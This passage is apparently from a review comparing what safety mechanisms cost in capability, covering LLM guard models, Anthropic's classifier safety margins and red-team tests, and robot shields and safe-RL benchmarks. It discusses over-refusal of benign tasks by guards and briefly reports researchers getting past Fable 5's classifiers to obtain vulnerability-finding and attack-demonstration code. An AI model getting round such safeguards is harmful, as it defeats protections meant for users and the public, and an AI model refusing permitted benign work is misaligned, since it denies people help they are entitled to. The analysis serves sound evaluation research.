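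Other combined scores also contain weights, though less visibly. Sun and colleagues take the harmonic mean of B, an agent's score on benign tasks, and 1 − H, where H is its score on harmful ones. This mean is low if either part is low, so a guard that refuses everything scores zero. When they added Tri-Guard to an agent running on GPT-5.1, the harm score fell from 21.71 to 13.66 and the benign score from 82.44 to 74.07. The combined score fell slightly, from 80.31 to 79.73, so the unprotected agent ranks first. An operator who considers harm even a little worse than lost help would reverse the ranking.

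### Equal effort in testing protection

All of these methods assume that the protection figures are comparable, but a guard's measured protection depends on how hard the testers tried to get past it. Suppose a team spends a week looking for weaknesses in A but tests B with an old public list of prompts. A's measured protection may fall from 95% to 85% while B's stays the same. To get back to 95%, A's operator has to tighten it and lose more benign tasks. The extra testing therefore makes A's capability loss look larger in a matched comparison, although neither guard's design has changed.

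A fair test uses the same tasks, number of attempts, feedback and definition of success for each mechanism. It should also let the tester adapt to each mechanism, since a fixed list of attempts favours any guard whose developers have seen it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes an automated test of this kind for cybersecurity. The tester can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, receives feedback when a guard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automated check then determines whether the tester reached its goal.

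Before the September comparison, Anthropic removed two broken tasks, added seven new ones and upgraded the grader. Older scores were no longer comparable after these changes, so it reran the test on all four models in the comparison, with eight runs each. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal difficulty, since an automated tester may be better at exploiting one guard's weaknesses than another's. Human testing is even harder to equalise. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal way around its safeguards. That result would support a ranking only against a model that similarly skilled people had tested for a similar time.

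### Tuning

Researchers must also put equal effort into finding good settings for each mechanism. Suppose all the settings of a mechanism are equally good, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 measured settings will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points better. A researcher who tries 50 settings of a new mechanism and 10 of its rival therefore gives the new one an advantage of about 0.7 points by chance. The larger search may also find a setting that really is better, and trying 50 settings of the rival might have done the same.

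Equal search budgets remove the unfair advantage, but both mechanisms' results are still too high. To correct this, researchers need to choose the settings on one set of data and measure protection and capability loss on another. A threshold that blocks 95% of harmful requests in the tuning data may block only 91% in the test data, and researchers should report the 91%. Oh and colleagues didn't use separate data for these steps when they tuned the threshold of their value-based filter.

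Sun and colleagues checked their training data for text copied from the tests and found no shared runs of ten or more words. This makes memorisation unlikely, though a guard can still benefit from training on similar tasks.

Someone who wants to install a guard as it comes needs its results at default settings, while someone choosing a method to develop needs to know how well it can do after tuning. Comparing one mechanism's tuned setting with another's default helps neither of them. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Tri-Guard was trained on records of agents at work, in the format its framework uses. The rival guards received no such training, so their results show how well they work when plugged into that framework, not how well they could work with training.

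In the same study, Tri-Guard's training raised the share of tasks completed across four agents from 26.53% to 72.68%. It also raised the success rate of attacks through tool results from 5.40% to 7.80%.

A sensitivity plot shows protection and capability loss across a range of settings. If both change slowly, a small tuning mistake does little harm, but if they change fast, the published result may not hold on slightly different tasks. Tightening B from 90% to 95% raises its loss by five points, while the same step raises A's by one. The pendulum results of Markgraf and colleagues depended heavily on the penalty weight, so reporting only one weight would have misrepresented the method.

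### A reasoning mode that made a guard stricter

A guard can become stricter even if its threshold doesn't change. Some language models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Sun and colleagues built Tri-Guard from one such model, Qwen3.5-9B. They switched reasoning on and off in the original model while it guarded an agent on AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmful and benign tasks.

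| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 97.73% | 98.30% |
| Benign tasks refused | 36.93% | 42.61% |
| Combined score | 71.75 | 69.68 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 176 benign and 176 harmful tasks. If that was the test's size, reasoning led to ten more refusals of benign tasks and only one more refusal of a harmful task. Reasoning also used more computation.

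Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the guard more conservative, which fits the refusals, but reasoning may have either moved the guard along its trade-off curve or put it on a worse one. To find out which, they would have to make the guard without reasoning stricter until it refused 42.61% of benign tasks, as the guard with reasoning did, and then count the harmful tasks it refused. This test could show little benefit, because the guard already refused all but about four of the harmful tasks. The result also comes from the untrained model, so it may not hold for Tri-Guard, which ran with reasoning off throughout. Still, anyone who compares two guards should report whether reasoning was on, just as they would report a threshold.

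### Is there "no free lunch" with guardrails?

If every gain in protection had to cost something, there would be little point in looking for better guards, and the only decision left would be how strict to be. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, propose a hypothesis close to this. They define three quantities:

- **Residual risk** is the probability that a guard accepts a harmful output.
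- **Utility impact** is the average loss in the usefulness of the output.
- **Usability loss** is the probability that the guard rejects a safe output, together with the delay it adds.

The hypothesis is that any attempt to minimise residual risk must reduce utility or usability, especially when inputs are ambiguous or someone is trying to fool the guard.

For a single guard with a threshold, part of this hypothesis is true by construction, because a stricter threshold can never reduce the amount of harmful or harmless content the guard blocks. The hypothesis is a substantial claim only if it also covers switching to another guard or improving the current one.

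Kumar and colleagues tested 22 guard configurations on five sets of mostly harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. They scored each configuration with a weighted F1, which combines precision with the share of cases the guard catches. On a set with only harmless prompts, an F1 of 0.92 would mean that the guard blocked about 15% of them. The table gives simple averages of these scores for six configurations.

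| Guard | Mean F1, harmless sets | Mean F1, attack sets | Delay on harmless sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.961 | 0.368 | 0.07 s |
| Guardrails AI | 0.828 | 0.682 | 0.36 s |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.26 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 0.967 | 0.820 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 0.915 | 0.878 | 1.84 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.05 s |

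Some evidence supports a trade-off. Across all 22 configurations, guards with higher average scores on attacks tended to score lower on harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of about −0.47. When Gemini was given a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of the detailed prompt, it caught more attacks but passed fewer harmless prompts and was much slower. This resembles the effect that Sun and colleagues found.

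But the study's own figures contradict the strong form of the hypothesis. Enkrypt AI's guard beat the one from Guardrails AI on every measure in the study, scoring better on all ten test sets and running faster. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, and its staff also created three of the five attack sets, so this comparison needs some caution. In a comparison that doesn't involve their product, Gemini with the detailed prompt scored at least as well as OpenAI's guard on all ten sets, though it took up to about 0.3 seconds longer. The detailed prompt also raised all five attack scores by 0.028 to 0.092 over a simpler prompt for the same model, while no score on a harmless set changed by more than 0.013.

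Kumar and colleagues found that none of their 22 configurations was best at everything. They report each configuration at only one setting, so a difference between two guards could come from their strictness or from their quality. To show that even the best guards face an unavoidable trade-off, researchers would need to vary the thresholds and compare whole curves.

### The case for deliberate false positives

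Anthropic deliberately chose a strict operating point for Fable 5, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at launch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained why. Because classifiers make mistakes and some people try to trick them, the company lets through only requests that look very clearly safe, which means blocking many that are probably benign. It calls these blocked but probably benign requests a safety margin. Someone who finds a narrow way past the classifier may then reach only harmless tasks in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

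Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

The argument is strong when a missed request could be catastrophic. In the imaginary example with 100 harmful requests in 10,000, tightening guard A from 95% to 99% is worthwhile if one missed request is worse than losing about 149 benign tasks. Help with a biological weapon would easily be worse than that. The comparison with a delayed release also matters, because a biologist who can't use Fable 5 for biology can still use it for other work.

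However, a margin catches only harmful requests that the classifier scores as slightly suspicious. A well-disguised request that it scores as clearly safe gets through however wide the margin is. The argument also doesn't establish how wide the margin should be. To decide that, the company would need to know how many more harmful requests each widening catches and how many more benign ones it blocks.

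An incident in June tested the idea. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. In its view, the technique had reached only a task within the margin. If so, the margin worked as intended. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, after the US government had placed export controls on the model, that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for this capability cost.

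### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's August update to the biology safeguards has the opposite gap. Anthropic reported an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks, its term for handovers to a weaker model. Either a better classifier or a looser threshold could have produced that drop. The table shows how, using made-up numbers for the same traffic before and after an update.

| Requests passed to the weaker model | Before | After, with a better classifier | After, with a looser threshold |
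|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Benign | 950 | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

The better classifier and the looser threshold each reduce fallbacks by 85%. The guard still catches all 50 harmful requests with the better classifier, but misses 30 of them with the looser threshold.

To tell the two apart, an outsider would need the share of harmful requests that each version misses, measured on the same examples and under the same definition of harm. The definition matters because the update changed the rules as well as the classifier. A request that was forbidden in June and allowed in August no longer counts as a miss, even if the model's answer is just as dangerous. The most direct test would be for Anthropic to loosen the June classifier until it caused as few fallbacks as the August one. If the August version then missed fewer harmful requests, it would be the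 better classifier at that setting. The test would also need to subject both versions to equally determined attempts to get around them.

On protection, Anthropic gave only its assurance that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, including dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses. It adds that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Its diagram shows that the update moved the boundary towards the harmful side, which narrows the safety margin, and Anthropic says the update also made the classifier better at separating benign from dual-use requests.

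There is some outside evidence that the classifier improved. The June *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* found that the guards blocked 11 of 15 virology questions and all 15 high-school biology questions. If a higher block rate means that the classifier scored the subject as more suspicious, a looser threshold alone would have released virology at least as readily as school biology. Anthropic now says that ordinary educational questions mostly get through while virology does not, so the classifier would have to rank the subjects differently than it did in June. But 15 questions per subject is a small sample, and the virology questions were harmless exam questions, so they provide little evidence of how the guards treat dangerous requests.

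A month later, Anthropic reported both measures for cybersecurity, giving the share of harmful examples that several models' classifiers flagged and how often they blocked legitimate work. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in the main test and blocked defensive coding far less often than Fable 5's. The classifiers for Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, blocked defensive coding even less often, but in a separate test they missed some of the forbidden requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A ranking based only on blocked legitimate work would have put Sonnet 5 ahead of Fable 5.1.

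These results and the equal-effort test, in which Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, suggest that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier is better, not just looser. They don't prove it, because a perfect score on the harmful examples can't reveal small losses of protection, and Anthropic also changed some of the cybersecurity rules. It kept the biology safeguards the same as in Fable 5.

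## What do shields and safety filters cost robots and simulated controllers?

How much a shield or safety filter reduces capability depends on how it detects unsafe actions and what it replaces them with.

### A shield that looks up the safe actions

One kind of shield works out every safe action before the robot starts. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a drone that crosses a city divided into square cells. A model lists the cells, the drone's possible moves and the places where the wind could carry it after each move. An algorithm then works backwards from the buildings:

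1. It marks every cell with a building as dangerous.
2. It adds each cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell, whichever move the drone picks.
3. It repeats step 2 until there are no more cells to add.

The unmarked cells form the safe region. During the flight, the shield allows only moves that keep the drone inside this region whatever the wind does. If the model is right, the drone never crashes.

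This worst-case view gives a rare gust the same weight as a common one. A more tolerant shield estimates the probability of a crash within a set number of steps, assuming that the drone flies as safely as possible after its next move, and blocks the move if the probability exceeds a limit. Könighofer and colleagues trained drones to deliver a package in wind that had a 5% chance of displacing them at each step, with shields that estimated the risk over the next 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still used the gap but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way round and earned less than with the tolerant shields. Most of that reduction comes from the constraint itself, since any drone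 that may take no risk has to avoid the gap.

An inaccurate model adds excess cost. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could do so until the next decision and still brake in time:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between decisions. At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs about 230 m. If the engineers are unsure of the brakes and assume a rate of only 0.5 m/s², it needs about 440 m, so the shield makes it brake 210 m earlier than necessary. Feng and colleagues address this with a shield that measures how the train responds during the journey and relaxes the rule as its estimates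 become more precise.

### A filter that solves for the nearest safe command

Thrust and steering angle vary continuously, which makes it hard to list every safe action in advance. A control-barrier-function filter instead solves a small optimisation problem each time the controller issues a command:

minimise ‖u − u_c‖² over all u in U

subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α · h(x)

The controller's command is u_c, and U is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the robot's state x changes under command u, so the left-hand side of the constraint is dh/dt. The constraint is the barrier condition on the safety margin h from the previous section.

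In that section's example, a robot 2 m from a wall can approach it at no more than 2 m/s. If its controller commands 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. If the controller commands only 1.5 m/s towards the wall, the filter changes nothing.

Replacing a controller's command with the nearest safe one can greatly reduce return even when the correction is small, as with the warehouse robot that stopped at the edge of the loading bay.

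The design also needs a suitable h, which is hard to find when the motors are weak. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a purely geometric constraint does not guarantee that the robot will always have a command that keeps it safe. Rahmadiansah's drone had this problem at its lower acceleration limit.

### A filter that keeps a fallback within reach

Backup filters start from a manoeuvre that the designers already trust, such as braking to a halt. Model predictive shielding, one version of the idea, tests each command in simulation:

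1. It simulates the controller for one update interval, typically a fraction of a second.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. It accepts the command if the robot stays safe throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

If the simulation is accurate, each accepted command leaves the robot with a fallback that the filter has already tested. Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter works much the same way.

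The test can be too strict because it depends on what would happen if the robot abandoned its plan almost immediately. Kim and colleagues simulated a car driving in a clear lane. Its backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane further over, and a vehicle in the lane between them could block that move. Going straight on was safe, but the filter still made the car change lanes because its safety check depended on the backup manoeuvre.

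A filter called gatekeeper reduces this problem by simulating many switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and letting the controller continue if the backup would work after at least one of them. Backup CBF, a third variant, combines the backup manoeuvre with the optimisation problem above. It defines the safe region as the states from which the backup would succeed, and solves for the nearest command that keeps the robot in that region.

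### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

These designs also differ in how they handle unsafe actions. Model predictive shielding replaces an unsafe action with the backup's action, while a barrier-function filter projects it onto the nearest safe one. A shield with a list of safe actions can mask the others so the learner cannot choose them.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) compared all three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Replacement performed best, even though it is comparatively simple to build. Reducing the reward whenever the safety check intervened also improved training.

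Both tasks reward the system for staying near a balanced position, so a safe action is often a good one too. The ranking may not hold where the best route passes close to danger, as in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues. How developers connect the shield to the learner also matters. Könighofer and colleagues warn that when a shield replaces an action, the learner can credit the reward to the wrong one, and they advise crediting it to the action that the shield executed. Masking leaves the choice among safe actions to the learner, but it requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions.

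### Where the filter leaves the controller alone

Kim and colleagues compare the three backup filters by their filter-inactive sets. A filter's inactive set contains every state in which it passes on the controller's command unchanged:

I = {x : filtered command at x = controller's command at x}

Gatekeeper's inactive set provably contains that of model predictive shielding, provided both use the same backup and gatekeeper's horizon is at least one update interval. Gatekeeper tests the single switching time that model predictive shielding tests, along with others, so it accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts.

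The result for Backup CBF is slightly weaker. If Backup CBF is inactive at a state and at all nearby states in its safe region, the controller can run unchanged for a short time without leaving that region. The backup works from anywhere in the region, so gatekeeper will find a valid switching time. This argument fails at the edge of the inactive set, where the controller may not be able to run unchanged for any length of time.

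The simulations measured the difference in two tasks. In one, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway with a single side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup manoeuvre was to retreat to the pocket. The other task was the highway drive. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

| Task | Filter | Controller left unchanged | Reached the goal | Computing time per decision |
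|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, the robot with model predictive shielding or Backup CBF went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got through. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then drove to the goal. Model predictive shielding left the controller alone almost twice as often as Backup CBF, but the robot failed with both. On the highway, the filters left the controller alone 60.8% to 100% of the time, and the car reached its goal every time. The unnecessary lane changes may have delayed the car or made the ride less comfortable, but the results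 include neither travel time nor return.

The proof also compares the filters only when the robot is in the same state. Once two filters respond differently, they lead the robot to different places, and the one with the larger inactive set could intervene more often over a whole run. The hallway task should suit gatekeeper, because the robot can cross the hallway only by committing itself for several seconds. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped create gatekeeper. With a short horizon or few switching times to test, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, but a longer search takes more computation.

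### Shields that accept a small risk

When some risk is acceptable, even an ideal shield has to block some safe behaviour. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless door and a door that leads to certain failure, and the robot may fail with a probability of at most 0.5. A robot that would take the bad door in only one room stays within this limit, but a robot that would take it in both rooms does not.

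The shield observes only the room the robot is in. If it allows the bad door in both rooms, some robots will fail every time. If it blocks the bad door in the first room, it interferes with a robot that would have obeyed the rule by behaving well in the second. No shield can therefore guarantee the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy. This conflict does not arise when the permitted risk is zero, because the shield can then evaluate each action separately.

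The more tolerant shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe avoids the conflict by giving up the guarantee. It evaluates each action on the assumption that the robot will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. If an action carries a 10% risk and the limit is 10%, the shield may allow it at every step, and after four such steps the total risk is about 34%.

Heck and colleagues build shields that do guarantee that an agent stays within the limit. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. The method then goes through records of an agent's behaviour and permits one more recorded choice at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The table shows how many of the agents' choices the shield allowed in a small drone-delivery task. The greedy agent optimised only for reward, the timid one learned to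 prefer safe choices, and the random one picked each action with equal probability.

| Agent | Chance of a crash without a shield | Allowed with zero tolerated risk | Allowed at 1% | Allowed at 5% | Allowed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Random | 96.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The zero-risk shield blocked almost half of the timid agent's choices, even though the agent would have crashed only 1.4% of the time without a shield. At a limit of 5%, the agent needed no shield, but the offline shield still blocked 14.5% of its choices.

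The offline shield learned from the agent's past behaviour, which could give it an advantage. An online version that started without data did only slightly worse in most cases, but for the greedy agent at 20% it allowed 53.8% of choices, compared with 65.6% for the offline shield.

The comparison also included an older type of shield, which blocks an action when it raises the minimum risk by more than a set amount but gives no overall guarantee. In the small drone task, with a 20% limit on crash risk, this shield allowed every action the greedy agent chose, and the resulting 24% risk exceeded the limit. In a larger drone task with the same limit, the older shield was both safer and more permissive than the offline shield. It allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's choices with a 13.9% crash risk, while the offline shield allowed 74.3% with a 20.0% risk.

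### Do intervention counts predict lost return?

Heck and colleagues measure permissiveness, the share of choices that the shield allows, instead of return. Permissiveness and intervention counts are easy to record and need no reward function. But once a shield starts to intervene, the intervention count is a poor measure of lost capability unless the effect of each intervention is known.

Two shields on a parcel delivery robot could respond differently when someone walks ahead of it in a corridor. One might cut the robot's speed by 10% for 40 control steps of 0.1 seconds each, which delays it by 0.4 seconds. The other might trigger an emergency stop at the last moment, after which the robot needs 20 seconds to restart. The first shield intervenes 40 times as often but causes about a fiftieth of the delay. In the geofence test described earlier, a single intervention also had a large effect: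 one rejected command ended a real drone's flight.

Permissiveness also depends on the policy. With zero tolerated risk, the shield in the table allowed a larger share of the random agent's choices than of the timid agent's, although the random agent was far more dangerous and would probably deliver few parcels.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, offer a case in which interventions were rare but the apparent cost was large. Their method, Aegis, produces very simple shields. The one for a quadcopter computes a safe command from the craft's angle η and its angular velocity ω:

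κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the neural network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. Shi and colleagues tested such shields on eight simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps on each. Without a shield, 7.9% of runs broke a safety rule. None did with Aegis or an earlier method, VRL. On average, Aegis intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs and VRL intervened 473 times.

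That is about one intervention in every 16,000 steps. But the average time to reach a steady state rose from 13.3 steps without a shield to 23.6 with Aegis, almost as slow as the 25.1 steps that the simple safe controller took on its own. If both results came from the same runs, each intervention added about 33 steps on average. The interventions may have come at the worst moments, or the two tests may have used different conditions. Judged by the intervention count alone, the shield would have seemed to have almost no effect on performance. Shi and colleagues do not give the settling time with VRL, so it is unclear whether the systems settled any faster with Aegis, which intervened less often.

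Intervention counts are more useful for finding out why a shield reduces capability. If two versions of a shield make the same kind of correction to the same policy on the same task, but one intervenes much more often, there is good reason to check whether some of its interventions are unnecessary.

### Repairing the controller instead of shielding it

If a new obstacle is permanent, operators can change the controller once instead of correcting it on every run. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with shielding.

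Their method uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. From any safe state, the value of B at the next step is at most λ times its current value, with λ between 0 and 1. B therefore never rises above zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A new obstacle can invalidate this proof. The repair method draws a box around the obstacle and makes changes only inside it. It first adjusts the last layer of the neural network that represents B. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both. It then checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

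Lv and colleagues ran both methods 200 times on each of four simulated tasks, with one, two or three new obstacles. The table shows the results with three obstacles. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear control problems. Higher rewards are better in every row.

| Task | Reward, repair | Reward, shield | Runtime, repair | Runtime, shield | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 54.59 | 51.30 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 |
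| B2 | 94.70 | 93.05 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 |
| Mountain car | 93.55 | 92.73 | 379.3 s | 1,010.0 s | 2,360 |
| Pendulum | −175.92 | −199.5 | 1,101.5 s | 1,841.0 s | 5,789 |

The repair method won on reward and runtime everywhere, but the runtime result depends heavily on the number of runs. The repair runtime for B1 is exactly the sum of the three repairs, which took 67.9, 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. Repair is done only once, whereas the shield adds time to every run. At the shield's average of about 2.9 seconds per run, repair on B1 becomes quicker overall after 34 runs. On B2 it takes 146 runs. If Lv and colleagues had stopped at 100 runs, the shield would have been quicker on both B2 and the pendulum.

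Failures may explain some of the 3.29-point reward gap on B1. The shielded system succeeded in 97% of its 200 runs, so six failed, while the repaired system never failed. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues subtracted 50 points for each collision. If they did the same here and all six failures were collisions, the penalty would account for 1.5 of the 3.29 points. Any failure is surprising because a shield is meant to guarantee safety, and it may indicate poor settings.

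The tuning was also uneven. Lv and colleagues tried five sizes of repair box and three choices of starting certificate for their own method, and three learning rates for a rival method, retraining from scratch. For the shield, an existing method called dynamic model predictive shielding, they give no planning horizon or other settings and describe no search for good ones.

Repair also has the advantage of adapting the controller to the obstacle, while the shield has to correct a controller that never learned about it. Training the controller with the shield present might have closed some of the gap. Using permanent obstacles also favours repair. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this, recommending shields for obstacles that come and go and claiming an advantage for repair only when changes are lasting.

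Their results give another reason to distrust intervention counts. On the mountain-car task, interventions rose from 1,265 with one obstacle to 2,360 with three, but the shield's shortfall against repair shrank from 2.11 points to 0.82. On B1 and B2, the shortfall grew along with the interventions. These shortfalls don't capture all the capability lost with the shield, because repair reduces capability too. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less on average than the original controller, and part of that loss comes from avoiding the obstacles.

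### Computing delay

A filter can reduce performance even when it changes no commands, because the robot keeps moving while the filter computes. In the highway test, Backup CBF took 27.9 ms per decision, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 28 cm. The simulated filter had to update every 50 ms, so a computer half as fast would have missed the deadline. The car would then have had to follow an outdated command or brake as a precaution.

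Delay can come from how a safety rule is implemented. Kim and colleagues rewrote gatekeeper to test its switching times in parallel, which cut its average computing time in the hallway from 10.86 to 1.30 ms without changing the robot's behavior.

Shi and colleagues designed Aegis to take less computing time than VRL by using a simpler rule. VRL checks each predicted state against a long polynomial with terms up to the fourth power, while Aegis needs only a linear formula and a threshold. On average, Aegis added 1.28 seconds of running time and 0.85 MB of memory, compared with 2.76 seconds and 3.34 MB for VRL. If those times cover one run of 5,000 steps, the delays are roughly 0.26 and 0.55 ms per step, which would matter little for a controller that acts every 10 ms. The difference could matter more on a small drone, since Shi and colleagues measured both on a server with 504 GB of memory.

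The comparison may also favor Aegis on interventions. Shi and colleagues used an automated search to find a threshold for Aegis that prevented violations with few unnecessary interventions. But they ran VRL with the polynomial degree its developers recommend, after finding that a linear version failed to produce a safe shield. With random thresholds, Aegis averaged 642 interventions, more than VRL, and 11.7% of runs broke a safety rule.

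More permissive shields can be slower. In the small drone task of Heck and colleagues, the online shield allowed more actions than the zero-risk shield but handled about 700 queries per second instead of about 2,700, including simulation time. That is about 1 ms longer per query. Many simulators pause while the filter computes, so the measured return doesn't reflect this delay. To include it, researchers can run the filter on the robot's own computer or make the simulator delay each command by the filter's computation time.

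## What do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks say about cost?

Developers can train a robot's policy so that it rarely acts unsafely, instead of adding a shield or filter. Researchers compare these training methods on standard benchmarks that score both task performance and safety, and a few groups have recently tested runtime filters on the same benchmarks. The scores are easy to misread because "cost" in this field means harm done, such as time spent touching an obstacle. A robot with a high cost may have lost no capability, so "safety cost" is a clearer term.

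### The constrained decision process

The benchmarks rest on the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a safety cost c for each step and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. The aim is to

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of an episode, and E is the average over many episodes. In the simplest version, c is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the second sum counts unsafe steps.

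In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that setting a limit on harm works better than a fixed penalty for it. A designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further makes no useful difference.

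Lagrangian methods, a common way to train under such a limit, use a penalty that adjusts itself. They maximise

return − λ · (safety cost − d)

and raise the weight λ while the average safety cost is above d, then lower it when the cost falls below. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead looks for the best change to the policy that respects the limit at each update. Both methods act only during training. Nothing checks the robot's actions once it is in use, so neither is a runtime safety mechanism.

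### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) turned this formulation into a public set of simulated tasks, 18 of them with safety constraints. A simple point-shaped robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects get in the way. The layout changes at random in each episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

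Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit d at 25, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still comply. To average over tasks with different rewards, they divide each return by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety. A violation score of 0.5 means a robot exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did. The cost rate is the average safety cost per step over all of training, also relative to PPO.

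| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, which also ignores safety | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that respects the limit above every agent that breaks it. Of two agents that respect it, one ranks higher if it does better on either return or cost rate and no worse on the other. By this rule, CPO ranks below every agent that respects the limit, despite its high return, because it went well over the limit.

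The 76% loss implied by PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 combines return given up to satisfy the constraint with return lost because the method failed to learn. On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero, and Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained methods struggled to learn to walk safely. Doggo did learn to walk with PPO, but nobody knows how much return it could earn while staying safe.

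### Later benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks, and tested 16 algorithms. In six of its tasks, robots earn more reward by moving faster but have to stay under a speed limit. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a 98% lower safety cost than PPO and a 45% lower reward.

Some of that 45% is unavoidable because the speed limit rules out the fastest running. But for a one-legged hopping robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept 58% of PPO's return, while CPO kept 73% and used only about half of the permitted safety cost. So at least 15 of the 42 points that PPO-Lagrangian lost were avoidable.

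PPO can also be a poor baseline. In one task, where a point robot pushes a box, a constrained method called RCPO got 5.3 times PPO's return and stayed within the limit. PPO can't have found the best policy, and neither did unfiltered SAC in the Circle test by Oh and colleagues.

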